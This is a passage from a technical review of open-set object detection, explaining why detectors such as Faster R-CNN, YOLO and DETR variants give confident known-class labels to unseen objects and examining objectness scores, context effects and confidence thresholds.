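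### DETR: a "no object" class

Sapkota and Karkee (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* that the two larger models in the YOLO27 preview replace the dense grid of predictions with *object queries*. Object queries come from DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* to detect objects without anchors or NMS. Each query is a learned input to the transformer and produces one box and one set of class scores. The standard DETR has 100 queries, far more than the seven or so labelled objects in an average COCO image.

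During training, an algorithm matches each labelled object to exactly one query. It picks the assignment with the best overall combination of probability given to the correct classes and box fit. Each matched query is trained to predict its object's class, and the unmatched queries are trained to predict an extra class, "no object". The scores are a softmax over the known classes and "no object", trained with a cross-entropy loss.

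Carion and colleagues compare "no object" to the background class of other detectors, but it also applies to duplicate detections. If two queries both produce a good box on the same horse, only one is matched to it, and the other is trained to predict "no object". This is how DETR learns to avoid duplicates. A high "no object" score can therefore mark either an empty region or an object that another query already covers, so one minus that score is an imperfect estimate of objectness.

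Since more than 90 of the 100 queries are usually unmatched, Carion and colleagues divide the loss for "no object" by ten. This raises the class scores in doubtful cases, as the half weight did for objectness in the first YOLO, but the effect is much larger. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between ten queries, one with the target "horse" and nine with "no object". The loss is then lowest at a "horse" score of 0.53, compared with 0.10 without the weighting.

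The "no object" class loses further influence at test time. When it has the highest score for a query, Carion and colleagues output the class with the second-highest score, along with that score, rather than discarding the query. If a query on a zebra gives 0.60 to "no object" and 0.35 to "horse", DETR returns a horse at 0.35, which passes a threshold of 0.25. They did this because it improved average precision on COCO by 2 points compared with discarding those queries. The gain comes from known objects that would have been discarded, and average precision gives little weight to additional false boxes with low scores.

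Many later detectors in the DETR line drop the "no object" class and use an independent sigmoid for each known class. RT-DETR, the transformer detector that Montoya and colleagues tested, is one of them. In a copy of Ultralytics' code on Hugging Face, RT-DETR's final scoring layer has one output per known class for each query and no others. An unmatched query has a target of zero for every class, as a background anchor does in RetinaNet. The zebra's confidence score is the sigmoid of its "horse" logit, which is 0.12 for a logit of −2 and 0.80 for 1.39.

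## Why does training leave unseen objects with high scores?

In each of these designs, the detector avoids labeling a zebra "horse" only if the zebra's "horse" score is low. Training raises that score on horses and lowers it on everything else in the training images, but it does not set the score for an animal that never appears there. Researchers have offered several compatible explanations for why the score is so often high, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

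### The loss has no term for unseen objects

The training loss is a sum over regions of the training images. If none of those images contains a zebra, no term in the sum depends on the zebra's score. The network still computes a score for a zebra, using weights that training adjusted for other objects. Wu and colleagues call such inputs "underconstrained". Du (2025) argues more generally, in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, that the usual machine learning methods minimise error on known classes and assume that test data will resemble the training data, so the boundary they learn around those classes is not conservative.

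Dhamija and colleagues' term for the danger, *open-space risk*, is older than their work on detectors. In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, defined it for a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer for one class. They treat each image as a list of measurements, which makes it a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Open space is the part of that space far from any known data. For the class "horse", the definition is:

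open-space risk = volume of open space labelled "horse" ÷ total volume labelled "horse"

Both volumes are measured inside a large ball, because the full space is infinite. A value near 0 means the classifier assigns the label "horse" only close to its training horses, and a value near 1 means most of the space labelled "horse" is far from any of them. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a straight boundary that has dogs on one side and frogs and birds on the other. The classifier labels every point on the dogs' side "dog", however far it is from the training dogs, so it also labels a raccoon that lands there "dog".

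Open space risk measures volume, and Scheirer and colleagues note that their formula leaves out how common each class is. A classifier with a risk near 1 might therefore make few mistakes if cameras rarely captured anything that fell in the open space. The definition shows how errors can arise, but finding out how many occur requires tests on real objects.

In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) built a test set from VOC. They kept fifteen of the twenty classes as known and deleted every training image that contained one of the other five, so the detector could not learn to treat those five as background. In one picture from their study, Faster R-CNN labels several sheep "cow" or "horse" with confidences of 90% to 98%. The researchers attribute such errors to the detector never having learned to ignore the class.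 A direct test of this explanation would compare the detector with one trained on the same images plus pictures of unlabelled sheep.

Wu and colleagues gave a trained detector further training on images of classes that resemble the known ones, treating every object in them as background. For a YOLOv10 model trained on driving scenes, this cut false detections on one set of near-OOD images from 701 to 133. The drop supports the explanation that unseen objects get high scores because ordinary training does not constrain those scores. The support is indirect, because the extra training may have changed the network in other ways too.

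### A one-feature example

Suppose a detector relies on a single feature, x. All background regions have x = 0, all known objects have x = 4, and training has produced this score:

score = sigmoid(2(x − 2))

The detector does well on its training data, scoring a known object 0.982 and background 0.018. But it scores an unseen object at x = 5 higher than any known object, at 0.998. The score keeps rising as x increases, and the training data has no examples beyond x = 4 that would lower it.

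A different function fits the same data exactly as well. The score sigmoid(4 − (x − 4)²/2) peaks at the known objects and falls off on both sides:

| x | What is there | Rising score | Peaked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Background | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unseen object | 0.119 | 0.378 |
| 3 | Unseen object | 0.881 | 0.971 |
| 4 | Known object | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 5 | Unseen object | 0.998 | 0.971 |
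| 8 | Unseen object | above 0.999 | 0.018 |

The two functions have the same training loss because they agree wherever there is training data. At x = 8, however, one assigns a probability near 1 to the presence of a known object, and the other assigns a probability near 0.

Their open-space risks also differ. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5, the feature can take values up to 10, and anything more than 1 away from a known object counts as open space. The rising score accepts everything from 2 to 10. Six of those eight units are open space, so the risk is 0.75. If the feature could go up to 100, the risk would be 0.98. The peaked score accepts only values between about 1.2 and 6.8, so its risk stays at 0.65 however far the feature extends.

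Ordinary detectors behave more like the rising score. Their last layer typically applies a sigmoid or softmax to a weighted sum of features, so increasing a feature with a positive weight always raises the logit. Longer training also makes the curve steeper. Changing the 2 in front of the bracket to a 3 lowers the loss on each training example from 0.018 to 0.0025, but it also raises the score of an unseen object at x = 3 from 0.88 to 0.95. Engineers usually limit this growth with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

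A tighter boundary still accepts some unseen objects in this example. The peaked score rejects the unseen object at x = 8 but gives 0.971 to the one at x = 5. A narrower peak would reject that one too, along with any horse that looked slightly unusual. The alternative is a second feature on which the two animals differ, and whether a detector's internal layers contain one is a separate question. Both functions give low scores to unseen objects at x = 1, so whether an unseen object gets a high score depends on where it falls along x.

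### What the theorem on ReLU networks proves

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a similar rise in score is unavoidable in classifiers built from ReLUs and standard layers such as convolutions. A *ReLU* is a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For almost any input, multiplying all its numbers by a larger and larger factor makes the softmax confidence in some class approach 100%.

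The proof has four steps:

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of the two, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights.
2. Increasing α moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one that it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one for good.
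3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. As that lead grows, the leading class's softmax score approaches 1.

For example, if the "horse" logit rises by 0.3 per unit of α and the "cow" logit by 0.2, "horse" leads by 1 at α = 10 and by 10 at α = 100. With only these two classes and no constant terms, the softmax score for "horse" is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

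The result doesn't apply to every kind of model. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, such a network spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from the type of function and isn't a necessary result of learning from examples, as the peaked score in the example also shows.

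The theorem does not fully explain false detections. Pixel values have a fixed range, so nobody can multiply a photograph by an unlimited factor, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until their classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits to 28.1 for one of house numbers. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images, so the problem also occurs with valid pixel values, at least for noise.

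The theorem has a second gap, specific to detectors, because it guarantees only high confidence in *some* class. In Faster R-CNN, that class could be background, which is the right answer for a zebra. In detectors with independent sigmoids, all the logits could fall as α grows, leaving every known class with a score near zero. The theorem does not apply to transformer detectors, because their attention layers do not divide the input space into regions with fixed weights.

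The largest gap concerns distance from the training data. A zebra photograph has ordinary pixel values and shares most of its visible parts with photographs of horses, so it is much closer to the training data than an input scaled by a factor of 100. In another experiment, Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its average confidence in its top class. It was 95% on test images of those ten classes, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, which consists of photographs of other everyday classes. They then trained a second classifier to be unsure about noise images and images close to them. Average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers, which look unlike the CIFAR-10 photographs, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to them.

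There is also evidence that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. In a detector, most candidate regions are background, so that guess would be a low score for every known class. The finding need not contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit along a path that real photographs do not follow.

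This fits the earlier finding that Faster R-CNN labels unseen objects less often the less they resemble the known classes. The more common problem seems to be that unseen objects share features with known ones. If the main cause were extrapolation into open space far from the known classes, we would not expect the rate to fall with distance.

### Partial cues

A detector learns whatever features separate horses from the background and from the other known classes. Four legs, a mane and a long head may be enough. If no other known class looks like a horse with stripes, a detector that ignores stripes does as well in training as one that checks for their absence. On this account, the zebra gets a high score because it has every feature the detector checks for.

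The features a detector learns to use may not belong to the object. Wu and colleagues looked for such features using *saliency maps*, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image contributed most to a result. For each box from a YOLOv10 model trained on VOC, they cut out the matching part of the network's internal feature maps and averaged it into a single map of activity. Strong activity mostly covered the body of the object in correct detections, but tended to fall on edges, corners or background texture in false ones. Many of the false "bird" detections were in green scenes full of trees, with the strongest activity on the foliage.

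Wu and colleagues suggest that the detector learned to associate leaves with birds from training photographs, in which the two often appear together. They also cite research on image classifiers which found that convolutional networks can work like a logical "or", where any one of several partial cues is enough. A bird detector that worked this way would respond to a beak and feathers, or to leaves alone.

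The maps illustrate this explanation but do not prove it. Averaged activity shows where the network responds strongly, but not whether that response raised the "bird" score or another score. Foliage has a lot of fine texture, so it might produce strong activity whatever the label. Each map also covers only the area inside its box, so it cannot directly show what the rest of the scene contributed. Proving the explanation would require changing the foliage and checking whether the "bird" score changes.

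Wu and colleagues also examined the false detections that survived both retraining and an OOD filter, and sorted them into three kinds:

- **Similar appearance at a class boundary.** The detector labels a white tiger cub "cat" and a narrow bench "chair".
- **Misleading context.** It labels a monkey on green grass "bird" and an offshore drilling platform "boat".
- **Similar outline.** It labels a plant with a bird-like posture "bird" and a clothed sculpture of a bear "person".

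These are researchers' interpretations of selected pictures, without counts to show which kind is most common. The kinds also overlap. For example, the drilling platform stands in the sea, but Wu and colleagues note that it also looks somewhat like a ship, so either its surroundings or its appearance could explain the label. These errors remained after two remedies, so they may not be typical of an ordinary detector's errors.

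The outline explanation must also account for the finding by Geirhos and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, that classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs are biased towards texture. A detector could use texture for some classes and outline for others. To test this, an experimenter could change the clothed bear's outline and texture separately, keep everything else the same, and see which change removes the label "person".

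### Experiments that change the surroundings

Controlled experiments have tested context more than shape, though mostly with known objects. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared COCO photographs of objects beside their usual neighbours with photographs of objects beside unusual ones. Average precision for Co-DINO, a transformer detector, was 5.4 to 9.5 points lower with unusual neighbours, depending on the version. Photographs of unusual combinations may be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated artificial scenes with controlled contents. In scenes with one main object and four others, a Co-DINO model scored 85.5 with typical companions and 77.3 with atypical ones.

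To check whether the rendering was at fault, people listed the objects they saw in some of the scenes. They found the main object 98% of the time when it was alone and 97% of the time when it was among objects that never appear with it in the COCO training photographs. An image classifier's rate dropped from 98% to 67%.

Changing the training images can narrow the gap, at least on the artificial scenes. When Gairola and colleagues pasted randomly chosen objects into a Co-DINO model's training images, the average gap on those scenes fell from 6.3 points to 1.7. They then favoured objects that rarely or never appear beside the largest object in the image, and added some generated scenes of unusual combinations, which reduced the gap to 1.0. Random pasting alone therefore produced most of the improvement. On real COCO photographs, the gap fell only from 9.2 points to 9.0 with random pasting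 and to 8.8 with the unusual combinations.

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut known objects out of COCO photographs and placed them on new natural backgrounds. They tested five detectors, including Faster R-CNN and a YOLO26 model. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while the number of false boxes fell by 33% to 61%. Strange backgrounds mainly caused the detectors to stop drawing boxes on the objects.

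That result is weak evidence against context as a cause of false detections, because the experiment could not have shown much of an increase in them. Zlotnikov and colleagues deliberately chose backgrounds without detectable objects, which removed many of the things a detector might mislabel. They also moved known objects into unfamiliar scenes, whereas the monkey on the grass is an unfamiliar object in a familiar scene.

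*Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) comes closer to the monkey's situation, because its experiment hid the object completely and left its surroundings visible. Faster R-CNN and YOLO still named the hidden object's class, such as a traffic light, far more often than the 1.3% expected from guessing among 80 classes. R-CNN, an older detector that crops each region out of the image before classifying it, did no better than chance, which confirms that the other two were using the surroundings. The experiment limited the role of localisation, so it is better evidence that context can determine the label than that context alone makes a detector draw a confident box.

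*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) used an explanation much like a saliency map, which indicated that a YOLOv6 model was using dog features to detect frisbees. When the researchers painted the dog out of a photograph, the model missed the frisbee. The foliage maps lack this kind of follow-up test, but this is a single example and again involves an object the model was trained to detect.

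*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector on seals from 44 photographs, each placed into 15 new environments, including offices and city streets. The detector missed only 42 of the 660 seals (6.4%), so it depended little on context. It also labelled some clouds and studio equipment "seal". The usual surroundings of seals can hardly explain the errors in a studio, which fit better with the first explanation, that training left the scores of such objects unconstrained.

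The experiments show that surroundings affect both whether a detector finds a known object and which label it chooses. They do not measure how many false detections on unseen objects are due to surroundings. Measuring that would require showing the detector the same monkey on grass, on sand and on a plain grey background, and counting the "bird" labels in each case.

### A first stage that is meant to miss little

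In two-stage detectors, unseen objects can also score high because the first stage, the region proposal network, is designed for high recall. The second stage can reject a surplus proposal, but it cannot recover an object that the first stage missed. According to Wu and colleagues, the network's objectness scores rely mainly on low-level visual features, and training does not explicitly optimise them for precision. An unseen object with clear edges can therefore rank high among the proposals, leaving only the second stage to reject it.

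The second stage could reject more boxes than it usually does. Faster R-CNN normally ignores the background score, but Wu and colleagues made it discard any box for which background had the highest score. On VOC images, precision rose from 54% to 70%, while recall fell from 70% to 65% and mAP from 40.2 to 39.1. On driving scenes, precision rose from 61% to 76%, and recall fell from 72% to 64%. Some of the lost recall came from discarding correctly labelled objects that were small or half-hidden. Many false boxes thus survive because the standard procedure ignores a score that the network has already computed. These figures come from ordinary test images of the known classes, so they don't show how many of the discarded boxes were on unseen objects.

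RetinaNet and the YOLO models make the same error without a region proposal stage, so a permissive first stage can't be the whole explanation. Even in Faster R-CNN, the second stage produces the high "horse" score, and its loss also has no term for zebras.

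## Does objectness respond to every object or only to known kinds?

Some detectors multiply objectness into the confidence score, so low objectness on an object of an unknown class, such as a zebra, would help keep it out of the results. YOLO's designers describe objectness as the probability that a box contains an object of a known class. Dhamija and colleagues prefer the term "generic objectness" because the score was also high for many objects of unknown classes in their open-set tests.

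Research on *object proposals*, boxes meant to cover every object in an image whatever its class, seems to contradict this. It finds that objectness fits the known classes too closely. The argument is that detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background and then miss many unseen objects altogether.

### How many unseen objects the built-in score finds

*UNCOVER* (2024) offers some numerical support for the view that objectness responds to objects of any kind. It ranked the boxes of one YOLOX detector, trained on street scenes, by the built-in objectness score and by an "occupancy" score designed to ignore class. The built-in score did only a little worse. On three test sets, its top 100 boxes found 49%, 76% and 94% of the objects, compared with 59%, 78% and 94% for occupancy. However, the training data included extra objects from LVIS, a dataset with very many classes, so a detector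 trained only on its known classes might do less well.

*UNCOVER* attributes the shortfall to SimOTA, which uses the classification loss when it picks YOLOX's positive examples, so information about the known classes leaks into the objectness targets.

Researchers who study object proposals usually train their models on the known classes alone. Kim, Lin and colleagues (*Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, 2021) trained on COCO photographs with boxes for only the twenty VOC classes, then tested on the other 60 classes. They measured *average recall* at 100 boxes (AR100), the share of objects that the 100 highest-scoring boxes cover, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Boxes on known objects didn't count towards the 100.

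Faster R-CNN's region proposal network, trained on twenty classes, had an AR100 of 20.0 on the unseen classes. MCG, an older method that uses hand-written rules instead of training, reached 24.9. If training had taught the network what objects in general look like, it should have scored higher than MCG.

*Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) concludes that learned objectness is poor at separating unseen objects from plain background. Like Kim and colleagues, it attributes this to the use of unlabelled objects as negative examples in training.

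### Scoring the fit of the box instead

Kim and colleagues' alternative, the *Object Localization Network* (OLN), keeps the two stages of Faster R-CNN but replaces the classifier in each with a prediction of how well a region fits a labelled object. As a result, OLN is never trained to tell objects from background.

The first stage predicts *centerness*, which is 1 at the centre of an object's box and falls towards 0 at the edges. If a location is l, r, t and b pixels from the left, right, top and bottom sides, then:

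centerness = √[ (min(l, r) ÷ max(l, r)) × (min(t, b) ÷ max(t, b)) ]

The second stage predicts the IoU between the refined box and the labelled one. The final objectness score is the square root of the product of the predicted centerness and the predicted IoU. For example, a location halfway down a horse's box, 30 pixels from the left side and 70 from the right, has a centerness of 0.65. If the network predicts this correctly and predicts an IoU of 0.80, the score is √(0.65 × 0.80), or 0.72.

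The choice of training examples matters as much as the target. To train its first-stage score, OLN samples 256 anchors whose IoU with a labelled object is above 0.3, and no background anchors. A region on an unlabelled camel overlaps no labelled box, so it isn't sampled and training doesn't push its score down.

OLN's AR100 on the 60 unseen classes was 7.3 points higher than that of a Faster R-CNN trained to separate objects from background without naming them. Recall doesn't measure whether OLN also gives high scores to grass and sky, which it never saw as negative examples. To check this, Kim and colleagues annotated every object in a set of robot photographs and measured average precision, which penalises false boxes. OLN was 13 to 16 points better than the standard approach, so its higher recall doesn't come simply from scoring everything high.

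Kim and colleagues also trained another Faster R-CNN, using the hidden labels to exclude objects of the 60 unseen classes from its background samples. This reduced OLN's lead in recall, summarised over different numbers of boxes, from 4.9 points to 3.0. Treating those objects as background therefore explains about two fifths of the gap. The full share may be larger, because objects outside COCO's 80 classes still counted as background.

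OLN's advantage shrinks when the same network also classifies objects into the known classes. Konan, Liang and Yin (2022), in *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals*, report that adding this task lowered OLN's recall on unseen classes by 6.2 points. Their own one-stage detector, which keeps classification and box prediction in separate branches, lost only 2 points.

*Self-Trained Proposal Networks for the Open World* (Inkawhich et al., 2022) describes a network that combines both kinds of objectness, with an adjustable balance between them. With VOC classes as the known classes, switching from the fit-based score alone to an equal mix raised AR100 on known classes from 58.9 to 62.8 but lowered it on unseen classes from 38.9 to 29.6.

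A fit-based objectness score helps a detector find the zebra but does not help it reject the "horse" label. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) describes a detector that uses such a score to label a box "unknown" when its objectness is high and every known class scores low. According to the paper, an unseen object can still get a confident known label, in which case the detector does not mark it "unknown". In a YOLO-style detector, which multiplies objectness by the class score, a higher objectness on the zebra would raise the confidence of the false "horse" label.

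### Removing the pressure on unlabelled objects

In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested the background-suppression account more directly. They took detectors trained on all 80 COCO classes and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further for a narrower job, on two small image sets. One set showed tabletop objects and the other showed car parts and damage. Each had 22 classes and 247 images, 185 of them for training.

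The researchers then returned to COCO photographs and looked at 21,861 objects of classes that neither set included. They counted an object as covered if at least one of the detector's top 300 regions had an IoU of 0.5 or more with it, whatever the label. Fine-tuning on tabletop objects reduced Faster R-CNN's coverage from 95.1% to 85.1% and YOLOX's from 92.1% to 82.3%. Fine-tuning on car parts reduced coverage to 78.7% for Faster R-CNN and 74.1% for YOLOX.

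If the detectors had learned during fine-tuning to treat unlabelled objects as background, preventing this should restore most of the coverage. Bui and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but left an anchor out of the objectness loss if it matched no labelled object and the original COCO detector had given it an objectness of at least 0.5. Such an anchor probably lay on an unlabelled object.

The rule removed at most 0.39% of the anchors but between 37% and 67% of the *negative objectness gradient*, the total push towards lower scores. This can happen because cross-entropy pushes each negative anchor's score down in proportion to its current value. Suppose three anchors score 0.9 and 997 score 0.002. The three contribute 2.7 to the total push and the 997 contribute about 2.0, so 0.3% of the anchors account for 57% of it.

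The change recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the lost coverage, an average of 1.24 percentage points, but the gain appeared in all twenty pairs of training runs. In Faster R-CNN, the second stage also learns to classify unlabelled objects as background. Applying the rule there as well raised the recovery to 19.5% for car parts and 23.0% for tabletop objects, but more than three quarters of the loss remained.

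Background suppression is therefore real, but it was a minor cause in this experiment. It may matter more in ordinary training, because COCO photographs with only the VOC classes labelled contain many unlabelled objects, while a few hundred close-ups of car parts probably contain far fewer. The lost objects also belonged to classes the detectors had once learned, so the experiment measured forgetting rather than the response to something new. It counted covered objects but did not record their scores.

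Most of the coverage was lost because YOLOX ranked other boxes above the ones it still produced on the objects. When Bui and colleagues counted all 8,400 of its candidate boxes instead of the top 300, the losses on three pairs of runs fell from 10.5 and 17.8 points to 0.8 and 2.4. They don't explain why the ranking changed. Higher scores on other regions could have caused it, even if training didn't directly lower the scores of the lost objects.

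They also compared 61 LVIS classes that the original COCO training had included with 691 that it had not. Fine-tuning lowered coverage of the 61 by 2.8 to 9.3 points, depending on the detector, but raised coverage of the 691 by 2.5 to 4.5 points. A class's starting coverage alone predicted the direction of the change, with well-covered groups losing coverage and poorly covered ones gaining it. This implies that the original detectors covered the classes they were trained on better than other classes, as the proposal researchers maintain.

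### What the detector computes but objectness leaves out

An objectness score could fail on unseen objects because the detector has no information that separates them from background, or because the detector has that information but the score doesn't use it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DualMem*, compared these possibilities in PROB, OW-DETR and Hyp-OW. All three are *open-world* detectors, which label unfamiliar objects "unknown" so that people can name them and add them to the known classes later. At the stage tested, their known classes were the 20 VOC classes, and the other 60 COCO classes served as unseen objects.

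Few of the boxes labelled "unknown" were on those unseen objects:

| | PROB | OW-DETR | Hyp-OW |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Make-up of the "unknown" boxes** | | | |
| Unseen objects | 9.1% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Background | 46.3% | 66.9% | 46.2% |
| Known objects | 23.9% | 18.7% | 22.5% |
| Partial overlaps | 20.8% | 12.3% | 21.6% |
| **AUROC, unseen objects against background** | | | |
| Objectness score | 0.642 | 0.526 | 0.516 |
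| Probe on the detector's own features | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.881 |
| Probe on SigLIP features | 0.871 | 0.828 | 0.888 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so objectness was slightly useful in PROB and almost useless in the other two. Xiao and colleagues then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a detector's internal features for each box. The probes did far better, so the features contained useful information that the objectness scores didn't capture. SigLIP, a separate vision network trained on images and text, gave similar results without access to the detector.

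The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on boxes labelled as unseen object or background, and the same 60 classes appeared in their training and test images. A probe could partly have learned to recognise clocks and giraffes rather than objects in general. The objectness score was trained without labels for those classes. A fairer test would be to train the probe on some of the unseen classes and test it on others.

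The choice of boxes also makes objectness look worse. The test included only boxes that the detectors had already returned as "unknown". If high objectness helped boxes get returned, most of the easy, low-scoring background was gone before the comparison. For OW-DETR, only 362 boxes were on unseen objects.

Some of the "background" in Xiao and colleagues' test may also have contained objects, because any box far from every COCO label counted as background. A high objectness score on an unlabelled traffic cone, for example, would count as an error. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) checked a similar set of photographs by hand in *Beyond Known Objects* and increased the number of annotated unseen objects from 433 to 1,853, even after dropping a few ambiguous images.

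Even with these problems fixed, the test would show only whether objectness separates unseen objects from background, because Xiao and colleagues left out the boxes on known objects. Objectness can reject a false "horse" label on a zebra only if it separates zebras from horses, which the test doesn't measure.

*DualMem* also includes a filter that removes background boxes from the "unknown" results. It crops the image to each box, computes SigLIP features, and compares them with stored examples of background and of unseen objects. If the 25 nearest background examples are sufficiently closer than the 25 nearest unseen objects, the filter discards the box. Xiao and colleagues set the cut-off to keep 90% of a separate sample of unseen objects.

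On PROB, the filter cut background boxes from 7.35 per image to 3.04 and discarded 6.4% of the boxes on unseen objects. Requiring an objectness of at least 0.60 instead left 5.85 background boxes per image and discarded 13.7% of those on unseen objects. The filter removed 45% of the background boxes from OW-DETR and 66% from Hyp-OW, but with Hyp-OW it also discarded 22.6% of the boxes on unseen objects, well over the intended 10%. Apples, frisbees and handbags were among the classes the filter most often misclassified as background.

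The filter needs labelled examples of the classes that are supposed to be unknown. Xiao and colleagues took theirs from a fifth of the COCO training images. The filter also leaves boxes with a known label alone, so a zebra labelled "horse" keeps that label.

Zhang and colleagues found more evidence that objectness leaves out useful information. They added a small estimator to Deformable DETR, a transformer detector without an objectness score. The estimator combines the detector's highest class score, the box's size and position, and the average strength of the active units in the last internal layer. They trained it on about 400 images with labels for both known and unseen objects. It separated unseen objects from background much better than the class score alone. The distance between the two groups' scores rose from 0.13 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

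### Does resemblance explain both findings?

Both sides could be right if objectness rises with an object's resemblance to the known classes. A detector trained on horses and cows would then give a zebra a high score but miss an odd piece of debris on the road. Researchers would call objectness generic if they looked at the high scores, or biased towards known classes if they counted the missed objects.

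Faster R-CNN falsely labels near-OOD objects more often than far-OOD ones, which fits this pattern. This evidence is indirect, because the rate of false labels depends on the class scores as well as on objectness.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements on Deformable DETR also suggest a score between the two extremes. The distance between the highest class scores of background and known objects was 0.53. Unseen objects were 0.13 from background and 0.41 from known objects, about a quarter of the way from background to known. This is an average, so a minority of unseen objects could still have scored very high, but Zhang and colleagues don't break the scores down by resemblance to known objects.

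Inkawhich and colleagues provide the best evidence that the range of known classes matters. They trained Faster R-CNN and OLN on different lists of COCO classes and measured AR100 on the classes left out:

| Known classes | Labelled boxes | Faster R-CNN, known | Faster R-CNN, unseen | OLN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 COCO classes | 623,000 | 58.3 | 36.0 | 44.8 |
| 20 VOC classes | 493,000 | 60.7 | 25.1 | 33.2 |
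| 5 VOC classes | 357,000 | 62.2 | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| Animals only | 63,000 | 67.1 | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| 20 VOC classes, 10% of labels | 49,000 | 51.8 | 20.5 | 25.7 |

As the list narrows, both detectors find fewer unseen objects. The training data shrinks too, but the last row suggests this isn't the main reason. With a tenth of the VOC labels, Faster R-CNN had fewer labelled boxes than in the animals-only case but scored higher on unseen classes (20.5 versus 13.5). OLN's recall falls just as clearly, so a fit-based score also depends on what the known objects look like.

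A weakness of this comparison is that changing the known classes also changes the unseen ones. When the detector is trained only on animals, the test objects are mostly furniture, vehicles and food. These are unlike the known classes, but they may also be harder to find for other reasons, such as size or clutter.

Results on satellite images of ships are harder to explain by resemblance. When Inkawhich and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN to find only warships, its recall, summarised over different numbers of boxes, was 65.6 on warships and 11.8 on merchant ships, even though a merchant ship surely looks more like a warship than a stretch of harbour does. When they trained it only on merchant ships, recall was 33.4 on merchant ships and 16.0 on warships.

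Inkawhich and colleagues think that the detector overfitted to details of the known ships, since it had at most 1,500 training images. Training could also have taught the detector to treat merchant ships as background if they appeared unlabeled in the warship images. OLN, which leaves unlabeled ships out of its objectness loss, reached 23.0 on merchant ships and 38.7 on warships. Resembling a known class may therefore raise an object's objectness score only if training hasn't treated similar objects as background.

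In *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make objectness independent of the known classes by adding a training penalty when a box's objectness correlates with its scores for those classes. On a set of aerial photographs with 16 of 20 classes known, recall of unseen objects rose from 39.1% to 52.9%. They also changed other parts of the detector, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

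A direct test of the resemblance account would need a detector trained on the VOC classes and several hundred objects of kinds it was not trained on, from zebras to scraps of tyre. People would rate how closely each object resembles its nearest known class. Using the detector's own features for the ratings would make the test circular, because the detector computes objectness from them. The experimenter would then record the objectness of the best-fitting box on each object, before multiplying it by a class score. The experimenter would need to compare objects of similar size, contrast and position, since a zebra often fills the picture and debris rarely does.

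If debris scored as high as zebras in matched photographs, objectness would be generic and the resemblance account would be wrong. The account would also be wrong if zebras scored as low as debris and far below horses, because objectness would then be specific to the known classes. If scores rose with resemblance to a known class, that would support the account, though something else that zebras and horses share could be responsible. To rule that out, the experimenter could remove every photograph of a horse, cow or sheep from the training set, retrain the detector and check whether the zebra's score falls.

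## Can a higher confidence threshold remove the false detections?

Raising the confidence threshold requires no retraining or extra computation, and it removes some false detections. However, it also removes some detections of known objects, because the confidence scores of the two groups overlap.

### How engineers choose the threshold

Some thresholds are simply defaults. Wu and colleagues ran their detectors at 0.25, the default in the YOLO series. Others come from tests on known classes. In the benchmark that Du and colleagues introduced with VOS, Faster R-CNN's threshold is the value with the highest F1 on known-class validation images. F1 combines precision and recall:

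F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On this benchmark, Lee and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5728 for VOC and 0.4006 for BDD100K.

Montoya and colleagues describe choosing the threshold with the highest mAP. Taken literally, this rule would always favour the lowest threshold. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) write average precision as a sum in which each box contributes the precision so far multiplied by the gain in recall. No term is negative, so an extra low-scoring box can never reduce average precision.

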